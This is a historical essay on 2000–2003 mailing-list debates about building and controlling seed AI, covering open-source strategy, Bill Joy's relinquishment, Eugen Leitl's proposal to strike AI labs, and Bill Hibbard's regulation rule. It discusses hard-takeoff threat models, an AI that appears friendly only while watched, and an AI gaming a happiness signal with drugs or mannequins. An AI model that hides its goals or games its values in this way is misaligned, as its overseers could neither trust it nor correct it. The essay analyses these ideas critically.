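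By 1 September 2000, according to Timelines Wiki, Yudkowsky had declared large parts of this strategy obsolete. In a note added to the Plan, he explained that he now understood seed AI better and that building one might take fewer resources than he had thought. A private research team would develop it in three stages, perhaps without any industry, with the old strategy as a fallback. He had published a new version of his design since January, but the Institute had not started writing the AI, so his lower estimate came from theory alone.

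Yudkowsky gave more practical reasons on 12 July 2001, when a list member asked why the Institute had no project on SourceForge, a website where volunteers work on open-source programs. He answered that open source works best when people already understand what they are building. Linux, for example, was not the first version of Unix. He added that volunteers want a running program that does something impressive, and an AI might need a great deal of code before it could do anything. Finally, open-source programmers work in loose coordination, while he thought an AI would need a very tightly knit team, especially at the start. He allowed that part-time volunteers might write clearly separable pieces as members of a closed project.

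Yudkowsky said he had learned this from reading Eric S. Raymond, the programmer whose essays popularised open source. But he had already recommended two of Raymond's essays in the Plan to support the opposite conclusion. He may have read them more carefully later, or his view of the task may have changed. Adding people helps if the work is mostly writing and testing code, but if everyone must understand everything, each new member has to coordinate with all the others, and the number of pairs rises from 10 in a team of five to 1,225 in a team of fifty.

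All these reasons concern what would get the AI finished, not whether open code might be dangerous. They also involve comparing an open project with a tightly knit team, which the Institute did not have.

### The *Wired* article and Tymes's complaint

The argument had become heated three months earlier, after some unexpected publicity. On 18 April 2001, Yudkowsky announced a draft on how to design a benevolent AI, in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (2001). The draft had taken him eight months and ran to 740 kilobytes, more than twice the length of the rest of his design document. He described it as a version for community comment before the official launch. *Wired*'s news site covered it in an article headed "Making HAL Your Pal", and by 19 April members of the Extropians list were arguing about the project under that title.

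In the Plan, Yudkowsky had hoped for a quiet approach to the Singularity, with rich supporters in Silicon Valley, no interference from politicians and no fad television programmes, but he doubted that this was possible. He thought somebody else would spread the idea if his supporters did not, so they should circulate favourable versions before hostile ones appeared. He had named *Wired*'s readers as one of the audiences to reach. According to Arctic Fox, SL4 subscribers had recently been discussing how the Institute should handle the media and whether to make a seed AI open source.

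The coverage brought ridicule as well as attention. Yudkowsky complained that he would have to face the same disbelief from the outside world that he had met from Damien Broderick. Eugen Leitl replied that Yudkowsky was real but his project was not, and sided with an anonymous critic who had written, "Call me when you have running code."

Adrian Tymes, who said he had built complex systems himself, agreed with Leitl but thought the project had promise. Many months earlier he had offered to help implement Flare, the programming language on which the Plan relied. Yudkowsky had asked him to wait for some notes, which Tymes never received. He now argued that publishing notes detailed enough for someone else to build from was "a practical prerequisite" to building the system. He said that one person could finish a complex project in theory but never would in practice, and that writing for others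 also forces a designer to find the gaps in a plan that seems complete to him.

Tymes's example supports the second argument better than the first. He had once posted a calculator for a plasma engine on the list and then noticed an error in his own figures that, as far as he knew, nobody else had found. Having to write for readers had helped him even without their corrections. A team could get much of that benefit by writing full specifications and showing them to only a few trusted reviewers.

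Tymes also thought the publicity made the matter urgent. People who could build the system might get in touch within days, and if Yudkowsky kept them waiting for weeks, the chance might not return for years. Tymes thought his advice could make the difference between a friendly AI around 2005 to 2010 and an unfriendly one in 2030 or later, though he gave that a single-digit percentage chance at best.

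Yudkowsky answered within half an hour that he would burn himself out if he tried to give everything to everyone. Work on Flare could not start until the Institute had a full-time person to run it, and its one full-time worker had other priorities. Yudkowsky had recently dropped everything to write a paper for Ben Goertzel's company Webmind on making its program friendly, and the company had then collapsed. Tymes replied that he had been volunteering to be that full-time person. He thought Yudkowsky was in too much of a rush to do the things that would let him finish. Tymes asked for running code, or at least a framework for it, instead of more papers.

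Samantha Atkins wrote that the decision against open source "hurts a lot". Atkins argued that a few pages of description on SourceForge would be enough to begin, without waiting to hire anyone, and that some people who wanted to help would write no significant code unless it was open. Two days later Gonzalez (2001), in *full-time open-source AI volunteer*, offered to work full time on Yudkowsky's design. Gonzalez was a web developer who had lost a job about a month before and would probably need another. The offer shows that volunteers existed, but also that a plan that depended on them would be precarious.

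### Flare

The quarrel was partly about whether Flare was worth having. Yudkowsky wanted a language for "annotative programming", in which programmers can attach labelled notes to code or data and the program can use those notes as it runs. He gave the example of the program that maintained his web pages. It read fragments of Python, an existing language, from a file and organised them by their labels. He argued that Flare would reflect how people think with annotations, just as object-oriented programming reflects how they think about objects. He had looked through the best-known languages and found none that handled annotations well.

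Samantha Atkins objected to basing Flare on XML, a format for labelling data so that different programs can exchange it. She called it repetitive and inefficient, and thought programmers could get the same features from Lisp, a much older and more flexible language. Matthew Gingell, another list member, said that attaching notes to code was neither difficult nor new. On 24 April Yudkowsky conceded that no complete document on Flare existed, so for the time being readers would have to assume that his short remarks about it were not stupid.

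Tymes's larger objection was that Yudkowsky's Plan credited Flare with making the later stages possible, but without a specification nobody could tell how. Brian Atkins answered that the Institute no longer relied on Flare. He called it "nice if you got it, but not absolutely necessary" and said the Institute planned to start coding its AI in Python late that year. He also warned readers that Yudkowsky's older documents were out of date.

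Tymes and Samantha Atkins did get their way on Flare. On 23 July 2001, eleven days after Yudkowsky said the Institute might open-source some of its tools, the Institute launched Flare as an open-source project under Dmitriy Myshkin. According to the article copied as *Yudkowsky*, the Institute quietly shelved it within a year because it had decided that inventing a new language for AI only showed ignorance of the theory the problem required. Timelines Wiki dates the official cancellation to 2003. Flare is therefore weak evidence about whether open development works, since its sponsors stopped believing they needed the product.

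### More workers, more rivals

Nobody in the April exchange on the Extropians list warned that an open seed AI would also help careless builders. Mitchell Porter urged impatient volunteers to start their own projects, using Yudkowsky's published design as a blueprint, and wrote "the more people who do that the better". Brian Atkins did not object, and added that volunteers could also comment on the draft on Friendly AI.

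The Future of Life Institute's 2015 essay *Should AI Be Open* illustrates the danger of openness with two imaginary scientists. Dr. Good discovers how to build a superintelligence and publishes the method, but waits to finish her safety tests before using it. Dr. Amoral downloads the method and switches on a superintelligence. Openness therefore risks letting the most careless builder set the pace for everyone. The risk is greatest if the first AI to take off gains complete control. In the earlier debates, Yudkowsky understood Leitl to expect this outcome. He wrote in October 2000 that Leitl seemed to believe rapid self-improvement would leave a single mind in control even if several AIs existed.

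A rough calculation shows when open development would be worthwhile. Suppose a careful team working in private, with no rivals, would finish in ten years and have a 50 percent chance of building an AI that turns out well. If the team opened its code, somebody would finish in five years. Outside scrutiny would raise the careful team's chance of a good result to 60 percent, but a careless group with only a 10 percent chance might finish first. If the world faces a 5 percent risk of destruction each year until the AI is built, the private project has about a 30 percent chance of a good outcome. Open development does better only if the careful team has more than a 57 percent chance of finishing first.

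| What openness achieves | Yearly risk of destruction | How often the careful team must win |
|---|---|---|
| Halves the time and improves the design | 5% | 57% |
| Halves the time only | 5% | 72% |
| Improves the design only | 5% | 80% |
| Halves the time and improves the design | 15% | 24% |

The last row is a problem for Yudkowsky, because the more anyone feared nanotechnology, the stronger the case for openness, provided that openness saved time. In July 2001 he argued that it would not, and if he was right, his fear of nanotechnology gave him no reason to open the code. But the table also depends on the assumption that secrecy limits the number of rivals. In the spring of 2001 Goertzel estimated that 15 to 30 people could turn Webmind's program into a real AI in one to three years. If other groups were that close, keeping the Institute's code secret would have done little to reduce the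 competition.

The Institute was probably also withholding the wrong thing. It declined to share its code, which did not yet exist, but kept publishing its theory on the web, where careless builders could read it as easily as careful ones. By its own account, better theory had made a small private team seem sufficient.

### The forecast of 2005 to 2020

The private team was slow to form. The Institute hired its second full-time employee, an executive director rather than a programmer, in March 2004. Its second official researcher joined that June. Later that year a fundraising drive raised $35,000 over about three months, far short of the $300,000 in the Plan's budget. The Institute had made its forecast conditional on funding, which partly excuses its failure to meet it.

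The Institute faced obstacles besides money. Yudkowsky recalled in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) that he eventually had to admit he was not ready to write code, in a field where researchers lose status for admitting this. In 2005, the first year of the predicted range, the Institute still had not begun a full-scale attempt to build its AI and was tentatively choosing between C++ and Java. Neither the Institute nor anyone else had built a transhuman AI by 2008 or 2010, the dates predicted as most likely, or by the end of 2020.

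## Proposals to ban, attack or regulate AI projects, 2000 to 2003

The Institute's slow start did not reassure people who thought that somebody would eventually build a seed AI. Den Otter had hinted at coercion without working out a policy, but from 2000 to 2003 other critics went further. Some wanted humanity to agree to give up the research, one list member said he would destroy dangerous laboratories, and another wanted the government to license and inspect AI projects.

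### Bill Joy and relinquishment

Bill Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, and had led the design of Berkeley Unix, a widely copied operating system. His essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" was the cover story of *Wired* in April 2000, and far more people read about the dangers of AI and nanotechnology there than had on the mailing lists.

Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, quotes Joy's argument at length. Joy expected molecular electronics to make computers a million times as powerful by 2030, based on thirty years of doubling every eighteen months. He thought assemblers would probably arrive within twenty years. He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics (in which he included intelligent machines) more than nuclear weapons, because their products can copy themselves and an individual could misuse them with knowledge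 alone, without rare materials or large plants. Joy called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He wanted humanity to agree on what to relinquish before an arms race made agreement impossible.

He gave few practical details. His model was the Pugwash conferences, where scientists had discussed arms control since 1957. When the *Washington Post* asked in March 2000 how he personally would stop the danger, he talked about Sun's efforts to be an ethical innovator, then said he was "trailing off."

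Joy's main premise, that a small group can do the damage with knowledge alone, makes his remedy harder to apply. A ban that most people obey would then give little protection. Joy wrote that ideas, unlike uranium, can be freely copied, so a ban would have to stop everyone from acquiring the knowledge.

Not all Extropians shared his aim, either. On 13 March, before most of them had read the essay, one member distinguished between the end of people as they are now and the end of any minds resembling them. Some Extropians agreed with Hans Moravec that robots would be humanity's "Mind Children", and that it would be no tragedy if the robots replaced everyone alive.

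Max More wrote the Extropy Institute's official reply, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He argued that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies with such large medical and military benefits, and that states had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are easier to detect. If only responsible people gave up the technology, he argued, hateful and power-hungry people would end up with it, so open societies should develop it faster and work on defences. In *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy*, a press release of 18 May 2000, More also called relinquishment unethical because it would leave people to die of ageing and disease.

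More's practical objection depends on how likely a ban is to hold everywhere and how much harm it would do if only some people obeyed it. Suppose the technologies carry a 30 percent risk of extinction if nobody restrains them, 5 percent if everybody obeys a ban, and 40 percent if only the careful obey. The ban then lowers the overall risk only if it has more than a 29 percent chance of holding everywhere. If partial obedience raises the risk only to 32 percent, a chance of about 7 percent is enough. More put the chance of global relinquishment at practically zero, which would rule out a ban in both cases, but he had no estimate of the harm from partial obedience. He also said that even a ban that improved the odds of survival might not be the most ethical choice, because he valued knowledge and progress above mere survival. Anyone who puts survival first would need estimates of these risks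 to judge a ban.

Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had alarmed Joy, agreed that the dangers were real. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), he argued that banning whole fields would drive them underground and give terrorists a monopoly on the expertise. He preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which researchers give up only specific dangerous designs. Nanotechnologists, for example, could agree not to build anything that could copy itself in the natural environment. In Ralph Merkle's "broadcast architecture", a machine could copy itself only after getting the instructions from a secure central computer. Kurzweil also wanted regulators and police surveillance.

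Kurzweil's examples of fine-grained relinquishment all concern nanotechnology. The nearest counterpart for AI would be a ban on programs that rewrite themselves, a restriction that Billy Brown had proposed for his own tool in 1998. Kurzweil was somewhat reassured by computer viruses, whose damage he estimated at less than 0.1 percent of the benefit of computers. But programmers learned to resist viruses by surviving thousands of them, so their success is weak evidence that people could handle a danger that might kill everyone the first time.

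In February 2001 Yudkowsky told the Extropians list that the threats Joy described were "more or less real" but that Joy's remedies were unworkable. Joy found more support outside the lists. *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), a June post, reports that the magazine printed letters from 85 readers and that most were favourable, which disappointed the post's writer. People who write to magazines are a poor sample of the public, but *Wired*'s readers were not hostile to technology.

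### "Eugene's nuclear threat"

Eugen Leitl, whose posts that year carry the name Eugene, also thought that relinquishment could not last. He was more worried than Joy about the speed of a takeoff. On 27 September 2000, list member J. R. Molloy suggested breeding new AIs from the friendliest existing ones. Leitl answered that the first AI to enter a self-improvement loop would wipe out all its competitors, and only then branch into different kinds. On that view, people would have no chance to learn from a bad AI and would have to act before it started if they wanted to stop it.

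Two days later Leitl said, "I would literally nuke individual facilities, if a convincing threat is present" (quoted in Yudkowsky 2000, *Eugene's nuclear threat*). He thought this should be standard procedure for "Armageddon class threats", and compared himself to the Peacers in a Vernor Vinge novel, who suppress dangerous technology by force.

Yudkowsky asked whether Leitl was so sure he knew better than the people running the facility, if they had the skill to create an AI, had worked hard to make it friendly, and believed the chances were as good as they would ever get. He argued that one group would create one mind, and that mind would create the Singularity. In his view, voting and laws make sense for people who have to go on living together, but this was a single engineering decision, and the best available solution was "to trust the engineer who makes it". He thought more politics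 would mean more coercion and a smaller chance of a good outcome.

Within an hour, Yudkowsky posted a correction. He trusted researchers' good intentions, but success also required competence, and he was "not screamingly enthusiastic" about the competence of whoever built the first AI. He said he had no choice, because any system of coercion would make matters worse.

A decision that can be made only once usually calls for more outside checks, because nobody can correct a mistake afterwards. Yudkowsky was willing to trust the competence of any successful team that showed a basic concern with Friendly AI. But a team can succeed in building a powerful mind and fail to make it benevolent, and by the time outsiders know whether it is benevolent, it is too late to change the decision. He had not always opposed force, either. A year earlier he had said he would be fully in favour of Zyvex conquering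 the world to keep nanotechnological weapons from everyone else.

### The size of the loss

Leitl defended his position by comparing the consequences of each side being wrong. In a passage that Yudkowsky quoted on 1 October, Leitl wrote that if he was wrong, the result would be "a bunch of dead researchers who wouldn't listen", but that if the researchers were wrong, an AI spreading through space would kill the inhabitants of planets across millions of light years. "Dunno, these odds sound good to me," he added.

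By itself, this comparison would justify attacks on very weak evidence. If an attack would kill 100 people and a hostile AI would kill all six billion people on Earth, the attack would save lives on average whenever the chance of catastrophe was above one in sixty million. No one could estimate a laboratory's danger that precisely, and counting alien populations would lower the threshold further.

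Yudkowsky replied that a mistake by Leitl could also destroy a planet, because the AI he destroyed might have been the one that would have prevented grey goo. Since everyone's life is at stake whether or not he attacks, the size of the population cancels out, and the deaths of the researchers are small by comparison. The attack improves the odds only if humanity is more likely to survive without that AI than the AI is to turn out well. If the AI has a 30 percent chance of turning out well, the attacker has to believe that humanity has a better than 30 percent chance of surviving without it. Leitl may have believed this, since he thought runaway AI was worse than grey goo, but he gave no figure.

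Yudkowsky also doubted the threat to other planets. He argued that if one small world could make a mistake on that scale, another world's mistake would already have destroyed Earth. Leitl replied that the destruction might be on its way. If it travels at close to the speed of light, its victims get almost no warning, so the fact that they have survived so far is only weak evidence that they are safe.

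Yudkowsky objected more broadly that Leitl's rule would let anyone kill over a disagreement about technology. Opponents of genetically modified crops could bomb the headquarters of Monsanto, which made them. Anyone who trusted AI more than uploading could kill the uploaders. He himself would have the right to kill Leitl on the spot, because Leitl might slow AI in favour of nanotechnology. Yudkowsky asked whether such a world would handle new technologies better than a non-violent one.

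Leitl answered that crops could never do damage on the scale of Armageddon, but that credible developers of grey goo would also qualify as targets. He said people were already free to attack whatever they liked, and the question was whether guards and threats deterred them. He had worked in an animal research laboratory and judged the risk acceptable. He wanted second, third and fourth opinions before any strike, and accepted that errors would still happen because doing nothing was also a decision. He did not know whether his kind of world would work better, but he would not rule out a solution just because it was unpopular.

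Limiting Leitl's rule to the largest threats leaves open who decides which threats those are. Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology would probably destroy the world and AI might save it, while den Otter feared AI more, so each could have used the rule to justify attacking the other's allies. The next day Leitl told Brian Atkins that his own interest was nanotechnology, specifically molecular circuitry, and Yudkowsky asked, "Didn't you just say those labs should be nuked?" Leitl had threatened people developing grey goo, not molecular circuitry, but a nervous outsider might have confused the two.

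### Finney's assumptions

On 2 October Hal Finney listed what Leitl had to assume in order to get from someone trying to evolve a self-improving AI to the end of humanity:

- The process produces an AI at all.
- The AI does not get stuck somewhere on the way to superintelligence.
- It wants to wipe out humans.
- It succeeds.
- Its success is a bad thing.

Finney spent longest on the possibility that a self-improving AI would get stuck. Decades of work had failed to produce an AI near human level. Even an AI as capable as a person with an IQ of 100 might not be able to improve itself much, because he doubted that such a person could contribute much to the work. A more intelligent brain would also be more complex. If complexity grew faster than intelligence, each smarter version would find it harder to work out how to improve itself, and progress would "fizzle out".

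J. R. Molloy replied that this made no sense, because a smarter brain is better at seeing how to improve itself. Finney had not denied this, but had argued that the problem might grow faster than the ability to solve it, so that each gain would lead to a smaller one. Yudkowsky had called this kind of stall a bottleneck in 1998. Nobody in the thread had evidence about whether the gains would shrink.

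If each of Finney's first four assumptions has a 50 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance of catastrophe is 6.25 percent. With six billion people at risk, the expected loss is still 375 million lives, so the list alone does not defeat Leitl's argument from the size of the loss. Finney's first two doubts, that the AI might never work or might get stuck below superintelligence, reduce the promised benefit as much as the danger, because such an AI could not save anyone from nanotechnology. The choice between attacking the researchers and leaving them alone depends more on what a successful AI would want and be able to do, and Finney thought Leitl was far too confident about that. He warned that people can imagine one future so vividly that they forget how many others are possible.

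Finney's last item annoyed Samantha Atkins. He had suggested that replacing humanity with a more aware and intelligent form of life "may not be entirely evil". Atkins answered that humans are also a curious, exploring form of life, and that ending humanity for ever instead of transforming it was "as bad as it gets". She asked what standard of good Finney could apply from outside humanity. A week later Robin Hanson sided partly with Finney, writing that if one thing must die for another to be born, it is not obvious which to prefer. Hanson did not object to caution, but expected AIs to develop slowly enough to learn to return people's kindness.

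### No Turing Police

Brian Atkins thought the argument was a waste of time. He told Leitl that the real world had "no Turing Police", the force that restrains AIs in William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*, and no sign of any developing. In the exchange that Atkins reposted, Leitl replied, "Perhaps there should be one." But Leitl said he was no good at politics and did not expect the threat to matter for two to three decades (until 2020 to 2030). He admitted that the argument had driven him to a position he had never dreamed he would hold.

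By that estimate no laboratory in 2000 posed a convincing threat, so under his rule Leitl had no reason to attack one. Instead he asked the Institute to check whether it would get what it was trying to build, especially if it used evolutionary methods, in which programs vary at random and the best survive. Atkins said the Institute had no plans to use them. He told Leitl to worry about others, such as Ben Goertzel, who had written that he was less afraid of evil AIs than of evil people using AI.

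Finney thought Turing Police were possible. He wrote that AI might take more than twenty years, because computer speeds could level off, software improved slowly, and AI researchers had a record of optimism. Companies would use each advance, so the public would know about intelligent machines long before a superhuman one existed. After Joy's "trumpet blast", the public might well demand restrictions. Brian Atkins answered that no government would outlaw a kind of software that already had a huge market. He argued that a government would have to allow research that produced smarter products while banning research that led to a general intelligence. He also asked whether officials would "watch every line of code" that every hacker typed, in an age of strong encryption.

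Dan Fabulich had raised much the same difficulty with den Otter about a legal ban on AI. It applies less to a limit on computing resources, which are scarcer than code. James Rogers, another list member, suggested such a limit in a message that Brian Atkins quoted. Rogers accused most AI projects of planning to flip a switch and see what happened. He wanted developers to restrict the AI's computing resources until they had contingency plans ready, since even a restricted AI would be useful and could pay for moving people off the planet. Atkins said the Institute was not planning such a careless launch.

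Yudkowsky had told Leitl that the Institute would first look for real friendliness and for sensible answers in cases the AI's programmers had not specified. The AI should also have changed its philosophy or design at least once without help and stayed friendly. Once it was clearly more altruistic than its programmers and understood altruism better, he saw no reason to hold back. An outside inspector could have applied the same tests. But the post gives no way to distinguish an AI that has these qualities from one that displays them only while people are watching. Yudkowsky himself raised this problem in 2003 as an objection to someone else's design.

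Samantha Atkins gave the longest reply to Leitl on 5 October. He had told her that he did not want permanent relinquishment, only for governments to carry out a "culling of the most dangerous branches" of research while humanity was in a vulnerable period. Atkins doubted that anyone could say when that period would end. She argued that culling without a clear goal and public support would itself be dangerous, and that the researchers killed would have been a large part of humanity's hope. Leitl also proposed finding brilliant but disturbed people early and locking them up. Atkins replied that sane people also make disastrous decisions. She wanted research open enough for others to notice a dangerous project early, and a picture of the future attractive enough to draw talented people away from such projects.

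An attacker would need to know whether other groups were close to success, as well as whether the AI was hostile. If several groups were close, destroying one would give the lead to the next, which would then have a reason to hide. Only a state could carry out the attacks Leitl described, and it would need to find the hidden groups and be willing to strike in other countries.

### June 2002: whose AI?

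Leitl and Yudkowsky returned to the subject in June 2002. Yudkowsky had said that the seed AI did not have to be the Institute's, and Leitl replied that if Yudkowsky built it, "it's most assuredly yours". Leitl said he would not trust anybody "who goes on two legs" to build a seed AI.

In his reply of 9 June, Yudkowsky argued that the programmers of a Friendly AI would have no special position. The AI would learn how people form and improve moral opinions, leaving out whatever was peculiar to the programmers, rather than copy the programmers' own opinions. He said that if Leitl was saner than he was, the AI should listen to Leitl, whoever had built it. This describes what the AI would do if the design worked, but it could not reassure Leitl, who had to rely on Yudkowsky's judgement that it would work.

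Leitl also objected to enforcement because he thought total control over everyone's physical surroundings was evil, whatever rules it enforced. Yudkowsky saw no moral difference between making a shooting impossible and threatening the gunman with life in prison, except that the threat caused more fear and pain. He had come to regret mentioning the Sysop, which people kept confusing with Friendly AI in general.

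Leitl treated enforcing a research ban as a separate question that could wait, but Yudkowsky called it "the crux of the entire issue". He argued that attempts to slow AI down would slow non-profit and university research before commercial research, commercial before military, and liberal democracies before rogue states. Leitl believed people could influence the date of a takeoff and its early speed. When Yudkowsky asked how, Leitl said he had no specific scenario. Leitl hoped to advance uploading while preventing seed AI. Yudkowsky replied that a world with enough computing power to upload millions of people would also have enough for someone to build an AI in a basement.

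Neither Leitl nor Yudkowsky would accept the burden of proof. Leitl said it fell on Yudkowsky because he was trying to change all the rules, and Yudkowsky said he could as easily place it on the person proposing a new regulation. Yudkowsky had the stronger argument on enforcement, because a measure that nobody can describe is not a reason to wait. But his ranking of who would slow down first depends on a ban working mainly through voluntary compliance. A limit on the largest computers would affect rich companies and governments before a small non-profit.

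### Hibbard's case for regulation

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin in Madison, posted *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) to SL4 and another list on 9 May. He accused the Institute of ignoring politics and quoted its prediction that any regulations Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". The Institute instead relied on the most advanced projects having the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to solve the problem of Friendly AI.

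Hibbard expected the most dangerous AIs to run on five-billion-dollar computers, whose owners, rather than the researchers, would choose the AIs' values. Companies would choose profit, and governments would choose political or military power. The Institute's guidelines left terms such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" undefined, so an owner could interpret them to suit itself. He thought only a strong public movement, working through elected governments, could make such organisations protect everyone's interests.

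Yudkowsky answered the next day that few people want to destroy the world and that the danger was doing so by accident. He argued that an owner who thought AIs simply do as they are told would fail to give one any intended values, selfish or not, so people fighting over its values were "fighting over who gets to commit suicide". He said he could not write guidelines that would make a project safe unless its researchers already understood enough to write them themselves. He also listed six beliefs about AI that he thought Hibbard's politics required, including that there would be no hard takeoff and no "first" AI, that AI morality was easy, and that officials could tell from a design whether it was safe. Hibbard denied holding several of them. He said he had never called safe AI easy, and he pointed out that government workers already regulated the design of nuclear power stations.

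In his reply, Yudkowsky agreed that the largest computers were the most dangerous, because with enough computing power people who understood nothing might produce an AI by brute force, and nobody could produce friendliness that way. A cap on computing power would address that danger without requiring officials to understand anyone's theory of morality, but he did not make this argument for regulation in his reply. He called for enforced limits of this kind in 2023.

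On 26 May Hibbard described three policies governments could adopt: prohibit AI, as Joy wanted; leave it unregulated, as the Institute and most of SL4 wanted; or permit and regulate it. He thought prohibition was technically impossible, because outlaws would build AI anyway, and politically unlikely, because people would want the benefits. He thought leaving AI unregulated was politically impossible, because the public would be frightened once machines became intelligent. He also put the probability that unregulated AI would be unsafe at "close to 1.0".

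If he was right about that probability, almost any regulation was worth trying, because there was little to lose. Someone who gave an unregulated project a 30 percent chance of success, as Yudkowsky had in 2000, would have to worry that a bad rule might lower that chance.

Outlaw projects are a problem for regulation as well as for prohibition. Hibbard answered that rules had to hold only until a safe AI arrived. Outlaws would have to hide their computers and staff, while legal projects might get government money on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He also assumed there would be time to regulate, since he thought intelligent machines were probably decades away, with years or decades more before the Singularity. He thought regulating the research of 2003 would be counter-productive, but conceded that regulation would be too late if the takeoff came too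 fast for governments to react.

### The draft rule

Yudkowsky then repeated a challenge that he said no previous supporter of regulation had met. He asked for one rule, specific enough to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe Singularity if a government tried to enforce it. Hibbard supplied one on 29 May.

His rule covered any machine that could learn, meaning that its responses to inputs change over time, and could perform at least a set number of operations a second, for which he suggested 10^15. Such a machine's only initial value had to be human happiness, as measured by a program that experts had trained to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. Developers could apply for exemptions for harmless learning programs that needed more computing power.

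In the strict version, only a government project could build such machines. Factories would put a device in every chip above a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of N, and the chip would stop working if it detected that it was part of a large cluster that had no inspection certificate. Hibbard borrowed the idea from a copyright-protection scheme that he opposed. The police would recruit informers, and treaties would set up international inspections like those for nuclear material. A milder version would license private projects and place inspectors in their design teams.

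Chip factories are few, large and hard to hide, so this part of the proposal answers much of Brian Atkins's objection about watching every line of code. The threshold was the weaker part. Hibbard's example of a likely site for the first AI was a Japanese supercomputer that ran at 4 × 10^13 operations a second, but the rule would have covered only machines at least 25 times as powerful. He admitted that a project might reach human level with far less computing power, and Yudkowsky's reduced estimate of January 2001, about 10^14 operations a second or below, implied the same. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as chips improve. Hibbard expected chips to stop improving at around 10^12 operations a second, but by the mid-2020s a single high-end AI chip could perform about 10^15 simple operations a second.

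Yudkowsky objected to the content of the rule, writing in a message that Hibbard quoted on 30 May that an AI could satisfy it by drugging people or by making "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" with happy faces. He argued that the design would seem to work until the AI had the power to replace people, and then it would kill them without warning. Hibbard replied that an intelligent mind would learn what makes people happy in the long run, such as family, freedom and friends. He said that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice motivated him, but that he had never considered replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

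Hibbard cares about his wife as well as the sound of her voice, so his example assumes what he needed to prove. An AI that values only the signal could understand what makes people happy and still prefer an easier way of producing the signal. Because the rule would be compulsory, every legal project would share this flaw. Hibbard's plan for controlling chips does not depend on that part of the rule and could have been used to enforce a different one.

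Yudkowsky added that if he were inclined to pass regulations, he would prohibit Hibbard's design, which he called "invariably fatal". He believed this specific rule would make the Singularity safer. Officials with access to a project's code could also check for such a design more easily than they could judge friendliness in general. But he did not trust lawmakers to choose the rule, writing that Congress "is not capable of understanding how little it knows". Hibbard said everyone would have to decide whether to trust their elected representatives or the Institute.

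Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, found the Institute's next theory clearer but complained that it still discounted politics. Hibbard (2006), in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, asked whether the Institute meant to build AI first and take over the world before governments could react, and if not, how it would get other builders to use its design without government action.

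## Ben Goertzel, Creating Friendly AI and the speed of takeoff, 2000 to 2002

Hibbard's plan for regulating AI assumed that inspectors would have years to find dangerous projects and correct them. As Hibbard noted in *SIAI critique*, Ben Goertzel suggested during the 2003 debate that a key difference between the two sides was how quickly they expected the Singularity to develop. Goertzel and Yudkowsky had disagreed about this since autumn 2000. Both wanted to build a general AI, and Goertzel already had a company with paid programmers working on one.

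### Webmind and its helpful servants

In an early description, Goertzel presented Webmind as a program spread across a network of computers. He intended it to be a "natural intelligence for the digital world" rather than an imitation of human intelligence. Customers could use it to search the Web or find patterns in business data, and he reported very good results in early tests on financial decisions. Webmind was based on the theory that a mind is a self-organising web of small agents that recognise and create patterns.

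Goertzel (2001) wrote in *The Webmind AI Engine* that his team spent 1997 to 2000 turning an incomplete mathematical design into a detailed one and writing much of the code. The company, Webmind Inc., had offices in New York and in Belo Horizonte, Brazil, and apparently employed up to 130 people. In a notice headed *Webmind Inc. Announces Bankruptcy Extremely Likely*, it stated that the finished AI Engine was to have human-level intelligence and had been due in mid-2002. The company closed on 2 April 2001. A week later, in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*, Goertzel (2001) described the experience of taking it bankrupt.

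Six months earlier, an SL4 member had asked Goertzel whether runaway AI worried him. In a reply of 1 October 2000, which Brian Atkins forwarded to the Extropians list, Goertzel wrote that he had no big concerns about an AI becoming evil from motives of its own, but he did worry about evil people using AI. He argued that animals are aggressive because they evolved among predators and rivals, while AIs on the Internet would develop by serving people, and the ones people found most useful would succeed. He did not know what their psychology would be like once they were no longer mainly servants.

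Goertzel attached part of a forthcoming book about societies of Webminds. He proposed programming each Webmind to be happier when those it dealt with were happy. By itself this would produce "a community of morons" pleasing each other, so the Webminds would also pay one another for intelligent answers. Simulations supported the idea, but nobody had yet built a large network of Webminds to test it.

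Goertzel thought this arrangement was vulnerable because a single selfish Webmind would have an advantage over compassionate ones. Its owner's rivals would copy it until the compassionate society dissolved. A central authority could not prevent this, because nobody owns the Internet. The only remedy he found was for compassionate Webminds to refuse to deal with selfish ones. But selfish Webminds would learn to disguise themselves, and some harmless ones would be mistaken for selfish ones.

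Ostracism could deter selfishness even if detection were poor, as long as Webminds needed to trade with each other for a long time. As a rough calculation, suppose an honest Webmind earns 2 units from each exchange and a selfish one earns 3, but the others have a 10 percent chance of catching the selfish one each time and stop trading with it once they do. The selfish one lasts ten exchanges on average and earns 30 units, while an honest one earns 200 in a hundred exchanges. Ostracism would not restrain a program that outgrew all the others within a few exchanges.

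Goertzel thought Webminds might be able to rewrite their own code in a decade or so, and he expected a long period in which AIs with commercial jobs would share the Internet with people.

### Indifference rather than malice

By January 2001 he was gloomier about where that period might lead. In an SL4 exchange with Yudkowsky that he copied to his weblog (Goertzel 2001, *Quasiperiodic Ben-blather*), he agreed that AIs would probably be free of human jealousy and aggression. But he thought they might end up indifferent to people, however warmly their programmers had made them feel at first. He argued that AIs would prefer each other's company, just as most people find other people more interesting than animals or computers. They would also compete for limited computing power. Two AIs that both wanted to create knowledge but disagreed about how to do it would want the same machines.

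Yudkowsky replied that evolution requires imperfect copying, and that a Friendly AI would not make copies whose goals could change. Goertzel answered that an AI unsure about an improvement would be sensible to try it on a copy first. He accepted that the first AIs able to copy themselves would try to keep their offspring friendly, but doubted that "the 99'th generation after that" would do the same. Eventually, he argued, kindness to humans might be "number 5,347 on their priority list".

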